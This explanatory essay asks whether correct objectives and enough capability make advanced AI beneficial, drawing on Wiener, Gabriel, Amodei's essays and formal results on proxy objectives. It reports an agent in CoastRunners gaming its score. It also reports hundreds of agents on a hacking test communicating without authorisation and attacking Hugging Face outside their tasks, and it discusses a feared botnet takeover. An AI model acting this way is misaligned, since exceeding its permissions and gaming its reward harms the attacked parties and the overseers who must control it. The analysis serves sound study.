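# Whether correct objectives and sufficient capability make advanced AI beneficial

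## What the claim says and how it could fail

The makers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system build or train it to pursue an objective, such as winning a game or spotting tumours on a scan, and its users then tell it what they want from it. Many hopes for advanced AI rest on the claim that giving a system the right objective and enough ability to achieve it will make people better off. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote a well-known essay in that spirit. Some who doubt the claim think nobody can write down the right objective, while others think a right objective would still leave much of the work undone.

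The claim is that if an AI system has a correct objective (O) and is capable enough to achieve it (C), the outcome will be beneficial (B).

A correct objective is one that matches what the relevant people want or value. There is dispute over which people are relevant and whether their passing wants or their settled values should count. Capability is how well a system can achieve an objective, whatever the objective is. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) uses a definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By that definition, a system can be extremely capable while pursuing a foolish goal. A beneficial outcome is an improvement in people's lives, such as fewer deaths or less pain. A high score on a medical exam or a finished task does not count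 unless somebody is better off for it.

The claim is conditional, so only a system with a correct objective, enough capability and no benefit would count against it. A system that does harm because its objective was wrong does not, since it never met the conditions. But a conditional claim can be true and still useless. It is true that you could get rich if you knew tomorrow's winning lottery numbers, but you have no way to know them. The claim's usefulness therefore depends on how often people manage to build systems that meet its conditions, as well as on whether benefit follows when they do.

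### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the problem of the objective in a 1959 lecture, published in *Science* as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He began with machines that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them. He concluded that a learning machine can escape its maker's effective control, then asked what happens when such a machine has a slightly wrong purpose. A bottle factory run for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he realizes he should have stopped it. Wiener also retold the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

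Wiener wrote that if people use a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for them to intervene, they had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Later writers often quote that line, but it applies only to machines that people cannot stop in time. The owner of a slow factory with a working off switch can tolerate a less precise objective. The line is also about avoiding disaster, and Wiener did not promise that the right purpose would bring good results. He ended the lecture by rejecting the assumption that faster use of new powers is always better.

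### Which objective is the correct one?

"What we really desire" can mean several things. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. He also separates the preferences people show in their behaviour from those they would have if they were rational and informed. These can differ even within a single request. Suppose a bus driver who sleeps badly asks his clinic's AI system to double his sleeping tablets.

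| Target | What the system follows | What it does for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he tells it to do | Orders the double dose |
| Intentions | What he means it to do | Looks for the best way to a full night's sleep, with or without tablets |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | Keeps the tablets coming, because he reorders early every month and has skipped two sessions of sleep therapy |
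| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | Estimates what he would choose if he understood the risk of dependence, perhaps a gradual reduction |
| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Declines the increase and arranges tests for the cause |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or his society defines it | Also weighs the safety of his passengers against his right to decide about his own treatment |

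Gabriel finds a problem with every row. Systems that follow instructions can take them too literally. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI agent trained to get a high score circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. Intentions are a better target, but people can intend things that are unwise, misinformed or cruel.

Behaviour is poor evidence of what somebody wants, since many sets of wants fit the same behaviour. The driver may have skipped therapy because he dislikes it or because it clashes with his shifts. Gabriel adds that people show preferences that harm them, as in addiction, and preferences for controlling or hurting others. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with little opportunity and hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation. A system that gave these people what they seemed to want would keep them deprived.

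Information and good reasoning remove some of these errors, but as Gabriel notes, following David Hume, a perfectly informed and consistent person can still have terrible ends. He considers interests a better guide, because people disagree less about the ingredients of a good life (health, shelter, education, friendship) than about most moral questions. But theft may be in a person's interest, and a list of interests does not settle conflicts between people. Values cover those cases but bring back the hardest questions of which values to use and who chooses them. Gabriel argues that, because people will not agree on one true morality, they should look for a fair way to choose principles they can all accept.

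Other papers identify the same weaknesses. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, and warns that a model that satisfies its users may still harm society. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives preferences a smaller role. It argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of those things but a poor target in themselves. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that research has tended to focus on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single human operator, which leaves out other people affected, such as the bus passengers.

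The meaning of the conditional depends on which target is chosen. If the target is instructions, engineers have a fair chance of meeting the condition, but meeting it does little to ensure benefit, because people ask for bad things. Benefit follows much more readily if the target is values, but nobody knows how to tell whether that condition holds. Identifying which row of the table each side has in mind makes much of the argument between optimists and sceptics easier to follow.

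### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

Wiener's warning implies that the right purpose is necessary for a machine to be beneficial, at least if nobody can stop it. The optimistic claim is that the right purpose is sufficient, given enough capability. A person can accept either claim without the other.

An explicit description of the second claim comes from people who reject it. In an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, Grietzer (2024) drew on a colleague's internal writings to describe what the institute calls the Berkeley Model of Alignment, named after a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The model divides advanced AI systems into those that have a human utility function, a mathematical ranking of outcomes by how much people value them, and those that are motivated to take over or eliminate humanity. Under this model, value learning, which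 means teaching a machine that ranking, is therefore "effectively necessary" for avoiding a takeover and "effectively sufficient" for a systematically good future.

Grietzer disputes both halves. He argues that full knowledge of human values isn't necessary, since people manage to be kind and useful to their friends without fully knowing what their friends care about. He also argues that it isn't sufficient, because understanding human values is different from caring about them, so a machine might learn the ranking perfectly and ignore it. He expects AI systems to work inside companies, states and markets, whose incentives will shape what the systems do. A firm under pressure to maximise profit can use a controllable AI in ways that harm the public.

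The first of the two arguments against sufficiency is weaker than it looks. Grietzer describes the Berkeley Model as concerning agents that *possess* a human utility function, and an agent that knows the ranking without acting on it does not possess it in the relevant sense. His point about companies and markets is harder to answer. The model makes most sense for a single very powerful agent that reshapes the world directly, because then no institution stands between the objective and the result. Grietzer accepts that such scenarios deserve attention, but he doubts that they describe near-future AI systems, which he expects to combine many AI and non-AI parts. The description of the model is also a critic's reconstruction, and Grietzer thought its assumptions had already lost support among technical researchers by 2024.

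The general claim that AI needs a correct objective to be beneficial is easy to doubt. A system with a crude objective can do plenty of good when its task is narrow and a person checks the output. Gabriel allows for something like this with his "minimalist" version of alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and tries to avoid unsafe outcomes. But he warns that a safe and reliable system could still be far from what is best.

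### The circularity trap

The claim that correct objectives and sufficient capability make advanced AI beneficial is true by definition if "correct" means "whatever leads to good results". Suppose a hospital installs an AI system and patients do worse. A defender of the claim could reply that the objective must have been incorrect, since a correct one would have led to good results. The same reply works for every failure, so the claim could never be shown false and would tell us nothing about the world.

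"Misalignment" usually means an AI system's departure from what people intended. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that because nobody can observe an intention directly, it is easy to decide after an accident that the harm was "unintended" and that the system must have been misaligned. He compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what a person could have known at the time. He imagines an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm to society, that system would count as misaligned under a test based only on hindsight, although it had done what its users wanted and nobody could have foreseen the harm.

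The remedy is to set the objective before anyone knows the outcome, in terms that do not simply mention success. "Reduce deaths from sepsis on this ward within a year" meets this standard, but "Do what is truly best" does not unless somebody says in advance what would count as best. Sufficient capability also needs to be defined in advance. If every disappointment is taken to show that the system was not yet capable enough, the capability condition becomes as empty as an objective defined by success. The benefit must likewise be specified in advance for a particular date and group of people, because a change that helps patients this year may hurt them in ten years.

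Values can still serve as a target. Gabriel notes that in practice a machine can only follow somebody's *beliefs* about value. People can write those beliefs down beforehand, but the beliefs may be mistaken. A system might then follow a community's stated principles faithfully and still make its members worse off. A real test of the conditional has to be able to produce that kind of result.

### Five ways to fail

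If the terms are fixed in advance, the hope behind the conditional can fail in five ways. The first is that the objective is wrong, as in Wiener's bottle factory or a news feed that uses clicks to measure what is good for its readers. The wrong objective is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Gabriel points out that even an "almost" right proxy can be disastrous when a system maximizes it, so more capability can make this failure worse.

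A system may also fail to pursue the objective its makers gave it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill found an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

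The forum post *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* calls choosing a good objective "goalcraft" and getting a system to pursue it "aimability". Respondents to the author's Twitter poll were about evenly split on which of the two "alignment" means. The two are also hard to separate in practice. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first learn to aim a machine and then give it whatever values they like. Many systems learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. That method suits moral theories that maximise a total, such as happiness, and fits less easily with rights, which forbid certain acts however large the total.

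In the remaining cases, the system does what its makers asked, and they asked for good reasons, but something other than intelligence may limit the result. Suppose the clinic's system gives the bus driver excellent advice and refers him to a sleep specialist, but the specialist has a nine-month waiting list, so he sleeps no better this winter. A more intelligent system could not supply another specialist, though it might find a treatment that doesn't need one. How often such alternatives exist is one of the main disagreements between optimists and sceptics. Missing data or a patient's refusal to consent can also limit the result.

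Harm to other people is a separate problem. A system has *direct alignment* when it pursues the goals of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Suppose every patient in the city has an AI assistant that books, cancels and rebooks appointments all day to get its owner seen sooner. Each assistant serves its owner well, but together they jam the booking system. The jam is an externality, a harm to people who had no part in the decision. *Social alignment* would require each assistant to take account of everyone else it affects. Großmann argues that a group of individually aligned systems may not be aligned as a whole, and points out that, in practice, AI can make applications and official filings so easy to produce that they overwhelm offices built to handle what people can write by hand.

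Finally, the gains may reach only some people, even if nobody is harmed. A medical system might work well in English but hardly at all in other languages, or cost more than most clinics can afford. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how one measures benefit. If average health rises but the sickest people gain nothing, someone who cares mainly about the worst-off will consider that a poor result.

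A defender of the conditional can try to treat these last two failures as cases of the first, by arguing that a correct objective would have counted the other patients and the people who cannot pay. That reply is fair if the target was everyone's values, written down beforehand, but circular if somebody adds the other patients to the objective only after the booking system has collapsed. It also does not cover a single considerate assistant in a city of selfish ones. Even if that assistant's objective is faultless, its owner cannot get an appointment until someone changes the booking rules.

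## The case that capable, well-directed AI will bring large benefits

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Amodei published in October 2024, makes the most detailed argument that capable AI will do great good. He describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right", so he mostly assumes the correct objective and asks how much good would follow, how quickly, and in which parts of life. Amodei was a biologist before he worked on AI, so he has expertise in one of his subjects, but he now runs a company that sells AI and has a financial interest in the whole argument. He admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI, and he calls his forecasts guesses.

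### Powerful AI and what limits it

Amodei dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" and instead writes about "powerful AI", meaning a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. It can do anything a person can do remotely with a computer, such as ordering materials or directing an experiment. It can complete tasks that take days or weeks as a good employee would, asking questions when necessary. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, which act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in 2024 he thought it could exist as early as 2026.

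The best systems of late 2026 fit part of this description. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei reported that AI had begun to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that some of the strongest engineers he knew had handed almost all their coding over to it. AI was weaker at long tasks. He cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had put an early version of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's test tasks could not measure longer times reliably. Sixteen hours is two working days, but 50% reliability is lower than a good employee's. AI agents can work together, as hundreds did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*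 (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, but he still placed "critical levels of capability" in the future.

Amodei uses the economic concept of marginal returns to work out what such a system could do. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays the same. An air force with plenty of pilots and too few planes, for example, gains nothing from another pilot. Amodei proposes applying the concept to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and over what period. For the bus driver waiting nine months for a sleep specialist, the marginal return to a smarter booking system is close to zero.

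He rejects the view that a superintelligent system would transform the world within days, saying that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He finds it just as implausible that data or social obstacles already hold progress back so much that extra intelligence would add very little. He names five limiting factors and thinks most of them weaken over time.

| Limiting factor | Why more intelligence does not simply remove it | How it might loosen |
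|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells, animals and people react at their own pace, and one experiment often depends on the result of another | Experiments on cells in a dish could replace some experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few results to choose between them | AI could speed up the building of a bigger particle accelerator |
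| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so far more computing power extends a forecast only slightly | Better measuring tools could make some complicated systems, such as cells, easier to understand, but chaos remains |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and governments are hard to change without harming or coercing people | AI could help to improve the system of clinical trials, or make some trials unnecessary |
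| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | It does not |

Some human constraints limit an AI system only because it is well behaved. Amodei notes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or hurt people to get results. The clinic's system could get the bus driver seen next week by forging an emergency referral, but a system with a good objective wouldn't do it. A correct objective can therefore delay some benefits. Most people would gladly accept the delay, but a forecast has to include it.

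### Biology

Amodei is most confident about AI's benefits in biology. He argues that powerful AI would do the whole job of a biologist. It would choose experiments, tell robots or human assistants how to run them, and invent new ways to measure things. Many biologists have doubted that AI would help them much, since an algorithm that analyses data cannot make poor data better. Amodei answers that they are picturing only a tool for analysis.

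He thinks biology gets about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that together these arguably drive more than half of its progress. Examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes in living organisms. He gives several reasons to believe a shortage of talent limits the number of these discoveries. The same few researchers often make more than one, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, which is part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects are often small and unfashionable, so money does not seem to be the main obstacle. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could work on them in parallel.

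Amodei guesses that powerful AI could multiply the rate of major discoveries by at least 10. Ten times the normal rate for 5 to 10 years would give 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and experiments on mice can't be rushed.

His evidence is limited because he looks back only at ideas that worked. For every neglected curiosity that led to something like CRISPR, hundreds that looked equally interesting may have led nowhere, and telling them apart takes experiments. He also mentions that promising work, including the research behind mRNA vaccines, often waited years because other scientists would not support it. More brilliant researchers would have helped only if somebody had listened to them, although a machine that needs no salary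 might have carried on longer without a grant.

Amodei expects the compressed century to bring prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, a lifespan of about 150 years, and reductions of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths. He says he has no rigorous method behind the list, and the cancer forecast shows this. Death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, which he takes to mean that human scientists are already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, 36% of the present death rate would remain after 50 years and 13% after 100, and reaching 5% would take nearly 150 years. AI would therefore have to do more than compress a century of progress at the current pace. The lifespan forecast has even weaker support, because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century mostly because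 fewer children died, and Amodei accepts that slowing ageing is a different problem.

### A drug that takes ten years

A medical discovery helps patients only once doctors can prescribe the resulting treatment. If a new drug would take 10 years to develop, 6 of them in clinical trials, and AI made the other 4 years of work ten times faster, the drug would arrive after 6.4 years. Even if AI made that work instantaneous, the drug would still take 6 years unless the trials also became shorter.

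Amodei accepts that there is an unavoidable delay of this kind, but points out that many projects can go through it at once. If a thousand projects start together, all of them can finish after 6.4 years, so the number of new drugs per year can rise tenfold even if each one takes almost as long as before. This works only if there are enough volunteers, doctors and hospital beds for all the trials. Trials of a hundred new drugs for the same rare cancer would compete for the same few patients.

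He also expects the trials to get shorter. Today's typical cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need very large studies to tell whether it is worth taking. A trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. A drug that obviously works needs fewer patients and is easier to get approved. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in 9 months, and Amodei thinks they arguably should have taken about 2. If AI-designed drugs worked so well that trials took one year, the drug in the example would arrive after 1.4 years instead of 6.4.

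COVID vaccines could be tested quickly, however, because so many people were catching the virus that researchers could soon see whether vaccinated volunteers caught it less often. Testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease takes longer, however well the drug works, because researchers have to wait to see who develops the disease. The AI-designed drugs that have reached patients so far have had to go through trials like any others.

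The most ambitious reply is that AI could find ways around the trials. Better experiments on cells and animals, or accurate simulations, might predict what a drug will do in people and so reduce the number of failed attempts. Amodei thinks this matters most for ageing, which takes decades to observe. He hopes researchers could measure biomarkers in the body instead of waiting to see how long people live. These markers are proxies, and he stipulates that they must be "non-Goodhart-able", a reference to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people make it a target. A drug might bring a marker down to the level of a 30-year-old without extending the patient's life. The only sure way to find out is to wait, so a capable system that is short of time may have to accept a less reliable objective.

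### Poor countries, governments and work

A cure does not eradicate a disease if most patients never receive it. Amodei notes that annual output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched only the rich countries. He is fairly hopeful about health because some inventions make distribution easier. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment every time they catch it, and a single-dose vaccine would remove that difficulty. Releasing modified mosquitoes that cannot carry disease would require only a few central decisions. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.

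He is less sure about economic growth, because an economy involves more human constraints than a laboratory and is too complex to plan in detail. Corruption and poverty also reinforce each other. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is 20% annual growth, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology.

At 20% annual growth, income that starts at $2,000 a head would reach about $5,000 after 5 years ($2,000 × 1.2⁵) and $12,400 after 10 ($2,000 × 1.2¹⁰). Amodei writes that sub-Saharan Africa would match China's current output per head in 5 to 10 years. China's is roughly $13,000, so at this rate it would take about 10 years rather than 5. This assumes that the 20% is growth per person. If total output grew by 20% a year and the population by 2.5%, income would be about $9,700 a head after 10 years, still nearly five times the starting level.

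The first half of the 20% has a precedent, since several East Asian economies grew by around 10% a year for long periods in the late 20th century. At that rate, $2,000 becomes $5,200 in a decade. Amodei credits planners who made a few good decisions, such as promoting exports, and suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might do as well or better. But other governments have been able to read about those decisions for decades, and few have matched the results. Perhaps they needed better advice than the textbooks gave them, but it seems at least as likely that many lacked the officials, public support or honest courts to act on good advice.

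Individuals can also refuse AI, as some people refuse vaccines. Amodei worries that the people least able to make good decisions may reject the technologies that would help them most, but he does not think it is ethical to force anyone. He expects most people to adopt useful inventions eventually, as they usually have when free to choose.

Amodei sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace". He argues that AI can help any side in a conflict and may be especially useful for propaganda and surveillance, which dictators need. He wants democratic countries to gain a lead in AI and share its benefits with others that join them. He also hopes AI could help courts judge more consistently and help citizens claim every public service they are entitled to. He calls these ideas somewhat vague and possibly too utopian.

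A dictator's surveillance system may be highly capable and do exactly what the dictator asks, yet leave the population worse off. An optimist can reply, as with the jammed booking system, that a correct objective would have counted everyone affected. But then the optimist's claim applies only where someone has already stopped governments from using AI for their own purposes, which Amodei says people will have to fight for.

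The essay spends the least space on work. If AI does 90% of a job, Amodei expects the remaining 10% to become more valuable for a while and to keep people employed. He thinks AI will eventually become so good and so cheap that the present economic system will stop making sense, and he does not claim to know what should replace it.

Amodei believes that intelligence helps invention very well but improves human institutions less reliably, so he is less confident about AI's benefits for poor countries, politics and work than for science. He wrote that fast growth in poor countries is "not what happens by default", and that the triumph of liberal democracy is perhaps not even likely. His view therefore does not support the claim that the right objective plus enough capability guarantees a good outcome.

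### How fast technology spreads

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's benefits to take decades to arrive, while Amodei expects them within years. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. It distinguishes the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns the methods into products, and from diffusion, in which society adopts the products. People benefit at the end of this process, and each stage limits how quickly that can happen.

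Electricity shows how long diffusion can take. Narayanan and Kapoor, drawing on work by the economic historian Paul David, explain that electric motors did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who installed electric power saved little. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around production lines, changed how they hired and trained people, and gave workers more freedom to organise their tasks. They had to work out these changes by trial and error, industry by industry.

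Learning from experience is slow when mistakes cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar way, as better technology allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because developers could not let the cars crash millions of times. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem in economic policy and drug testing, where society will rightly refuse to allow fast experiments on people. They also looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction for decisions about individuals, such as estimating who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old methods, partly because complicated models are harder to check for safety.

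The number of people who use AI can also overstate how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that businesses were adopting AI much faster than any previous technology. He accepted that some would need years, but predicted that new companies would help the slow ones adopt it or replace them.

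That answer is convincing for an industry such as software, where a new firm can win customers from an old one. It is much less convincing for a public hospital or a tax office, which a competitor cannot put out of business. Competition may also distribute the benefits unfairly. Amodei himself fears that fast-moving companies could concentrate wealth in Silicon Valley and leave other regions behind.

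Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, so better AI does not by itself refute it. Their forecast would fail if hospitals, schools and companies reorganised around AI in a few years and people's lives improved as a result. Measured productivity is better evidence about that than AI's test scores.

Much of the disagreement with Amodei is about whether AI can do the slow work itself. His "country of geniuses" could design the products, train the staff and redesign the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will remain a tool under human control and will seldom do much better than people who use AI. If they are wrong, the history of electric motors is a poor guide, because motors could not help redesign the factories that used them. But an AI planner would still have to persuade the owner to rebuild, find the money and wait for construction.

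Another critique, oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts the slow start but objects that a technology can affect the world gradually at first without being continuous with earlier technologies. The logic is sound, but it isn't a reason to expect the later stages to be quick.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu made an especially low estimate, that AI would add at most 0.66% over a whole decade to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He multiplied the share of economic tasks that AI could profitably take over in that time, about 4.6%, by the average saving on them, about 14.4%. By comparison, growth of 10% a year would multiply output by 2.6 over a decade.

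Optimists can reply that Acemoglu considered what the AI of the early 2020s could do with existing tasks. His calculation includes neither a cure for cancer nor a system that can do most people's jobs. If AI could do half of all tasks at half the cost, his formula would give a gain of 25%, or a little over 2% a year for a decade. That figure is rough, because the formula is an approximation that works best for small changes. Still, doing today's work more cheaply would fall far short of growth at 10% or 20% a year. Most of that growth would have to come from new inventions and from building far more factories and machines, and both are subject to the limits on Amodei's list.

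Other critics think Amodei and his fellow optimists pay too little attention to society. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who imagine that advanced AI will remove the waste from human institutions and leave only progress. Amodei is more careful than that, but his framework treats laws and customs mainly as things that slow intelligence down. Institutions can also help make a technology useful, since factory owners needed new working practices to benefit from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor add in their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that the effects on society are hard to predict from the technology alone. Few observers foresaw how many people would adopt chatbots as companions, and AI had not manipulated elections in the way many had expected.

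### What Amodei changed in 2026

Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* appeared on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei repeats his definition of powerful AI but no longer assumes that everything goes right. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million geniuses appeared in about 2027. The country might have hostile goals, or it might obey anyone, including terrorists or a dictator. Even if it caused no violence, it might put most people out of work or change life so fast that other things went wrong.

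Only the first of those fears involves an AI ignoring its instructions. An army of obedient geniuses is dangerous because it serves whoever controls it. Amodei also imagines people who let an AI tell them what to do at every moment and live well by most measures, but without freedom or pride in what they have done. To avoid this, he wants AI models to serve their users' long-term interests in a way that thoughtful people would endorse. That target was easy to overlook in 2024, when the main examples were diseases, which nobody wants.

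He became more pessimistic about work, now predicting that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In the past, people who lost farm work could move to factories, but Amodei argues that AI will be able to do many of the new jobs too, and that developers will quickly fix the weaknesses that would have left work for people. He recommends better data on job losses, more philanthropy and higher taxes on the rich, and he worries that extreme wealth could give a few people control of government. He also became more hopeful about growth outside poor countries. In the earlier essay he had called 20% annual growth in the developing world a dream scenario, but when he later summarized that essay, he wrote that sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year may be possible, without limiting the claim to developing countries.

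In January Amodei also thought it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought a slight slowdown was possible if democracies denied those countries advanced chips. By September he was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons for the change. AI was beginning to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

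He proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this lets outsiders check Anthropic without slowing it down, and that any real slowing depends on others. OpenAI head Sam Altman agreed with the call for pacing and also promised to admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026).

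In September, Amodei still believed that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. In 2024 he had counted those years from the arrival of powerful AI, but now he was counting from the present. He did not explain how slower AI development would affect that date. A delay may bring the cures closer if it prevents a disaster, but if there was no disaster to prevent, it will have made some patients wait needlessly.

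Amodei's attitude to institutions changed more than his forecasts did. In the first essay, he mostly treats slow institutions as a cause of delayed benefits, as when clinical trials hold up a good drug. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello, and warns that protection may come too late. A follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), calls for laws that require risk assessments, testing and independent evaluators, and that limit how fast AI may improve itself. In it, Amodei maintains that the right choices by builders and governments can make the risks "very small".

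In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If the complaint is about benefits, it is unfair to Amodei's 2024 essay, which argued for them at length, field by field. The complaint is fair about objectives, because Amodei began by assuming that somebody would build powerful AI with the right objectives, and two years later he was asking for more time to learn how to build it.

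## Formal results on writing a correct objective

Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have studied mathematically whether anyone can write the right objective for a powerful system, and most of their results are discouraging. Each theorem is guaranteed to hold only under simplifying assumptions, so its relevance to a real AI system depends on how closely that system resembles the one in the proof. Most of the proofs concern a system that maximises a numerical reward, or utility.

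### What happens to things the objective leaves out

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved because his food turned to gold too. He wanted gold, but his wish left out his need to eat. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when such an omission is harmful.

Their model describes the world by L attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise its score on that proxy. It takes resources from the other attributes because they add nothing to the score.

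Suppose a clinic has 10 units of staff time to divide between the number of patients it sees (q) and continuity of care (c), meaning that patients see a doctor who knows them. The true value of its work is √q + √c, so each extra unit of either adds less value than the one before. The clinic starts with q = 3 and c = 7, then installs a scheduling system that is rewarded only for q.

| Patients seen (q) | Continuity (c) | The system's reward | True value |
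|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The system helps at first, because the clinic was seeing too few patients. True value peaks at an even split and then falls to 3.16, far below its starting value, while the reward keeps rising. A manager who checked the results at q = 5 would have thought the system was working well. A better optimiser would only have reached the last row sooner.

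The clinic example illustrates the mechanism, but its losses stop when continuity reaches zero, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility can fall below any given level. Their result requires two conditions. First, going too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to get bad enough. When both conditions hold, any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start, however carefully the person chose the attributes it includes. Without compactness, a system can maximize some incomplete proxy while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

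An omission can be harmless when these conditions do not hold. A proxy that ignores the colour of the waiting room can do little damage, because no colour is very bad. But safety can become very bad, and so can the health of people whom a system overlooks because it uses medical spending as a proxy for medical need. The model also assumes that every attribute uses up resources, so it excludes cases in which improving one attribute improves another, as when a doctor who sees more patients becomes more skilled.

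A proxy can also fail when it rewards the right goal but gives a little credit for the means of reaching it. Suppose a research system earns 100 points for each cure and then needs 1,000 days of ordinary work before it can attempt another, so it averages about 0.1 points a day. Its designer then adds 1 point, which is 1% of the value of a cure, for every day on which it has a promising drug candidate. The system now scores highest by keeping the candidate and never testing it, so patients get no cures. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a result of this kind for an agent that must spend a long time in an ordinary state after each success.

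Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies for omissions, one of which is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy does not mention. In the clinic, this would prevent both the harm and the benefit. It would hold c at 7, and since there are no spare units, q would stay at 3. The rule works better where resources lie idle, but it requires the system to protect things that nobody has listed.

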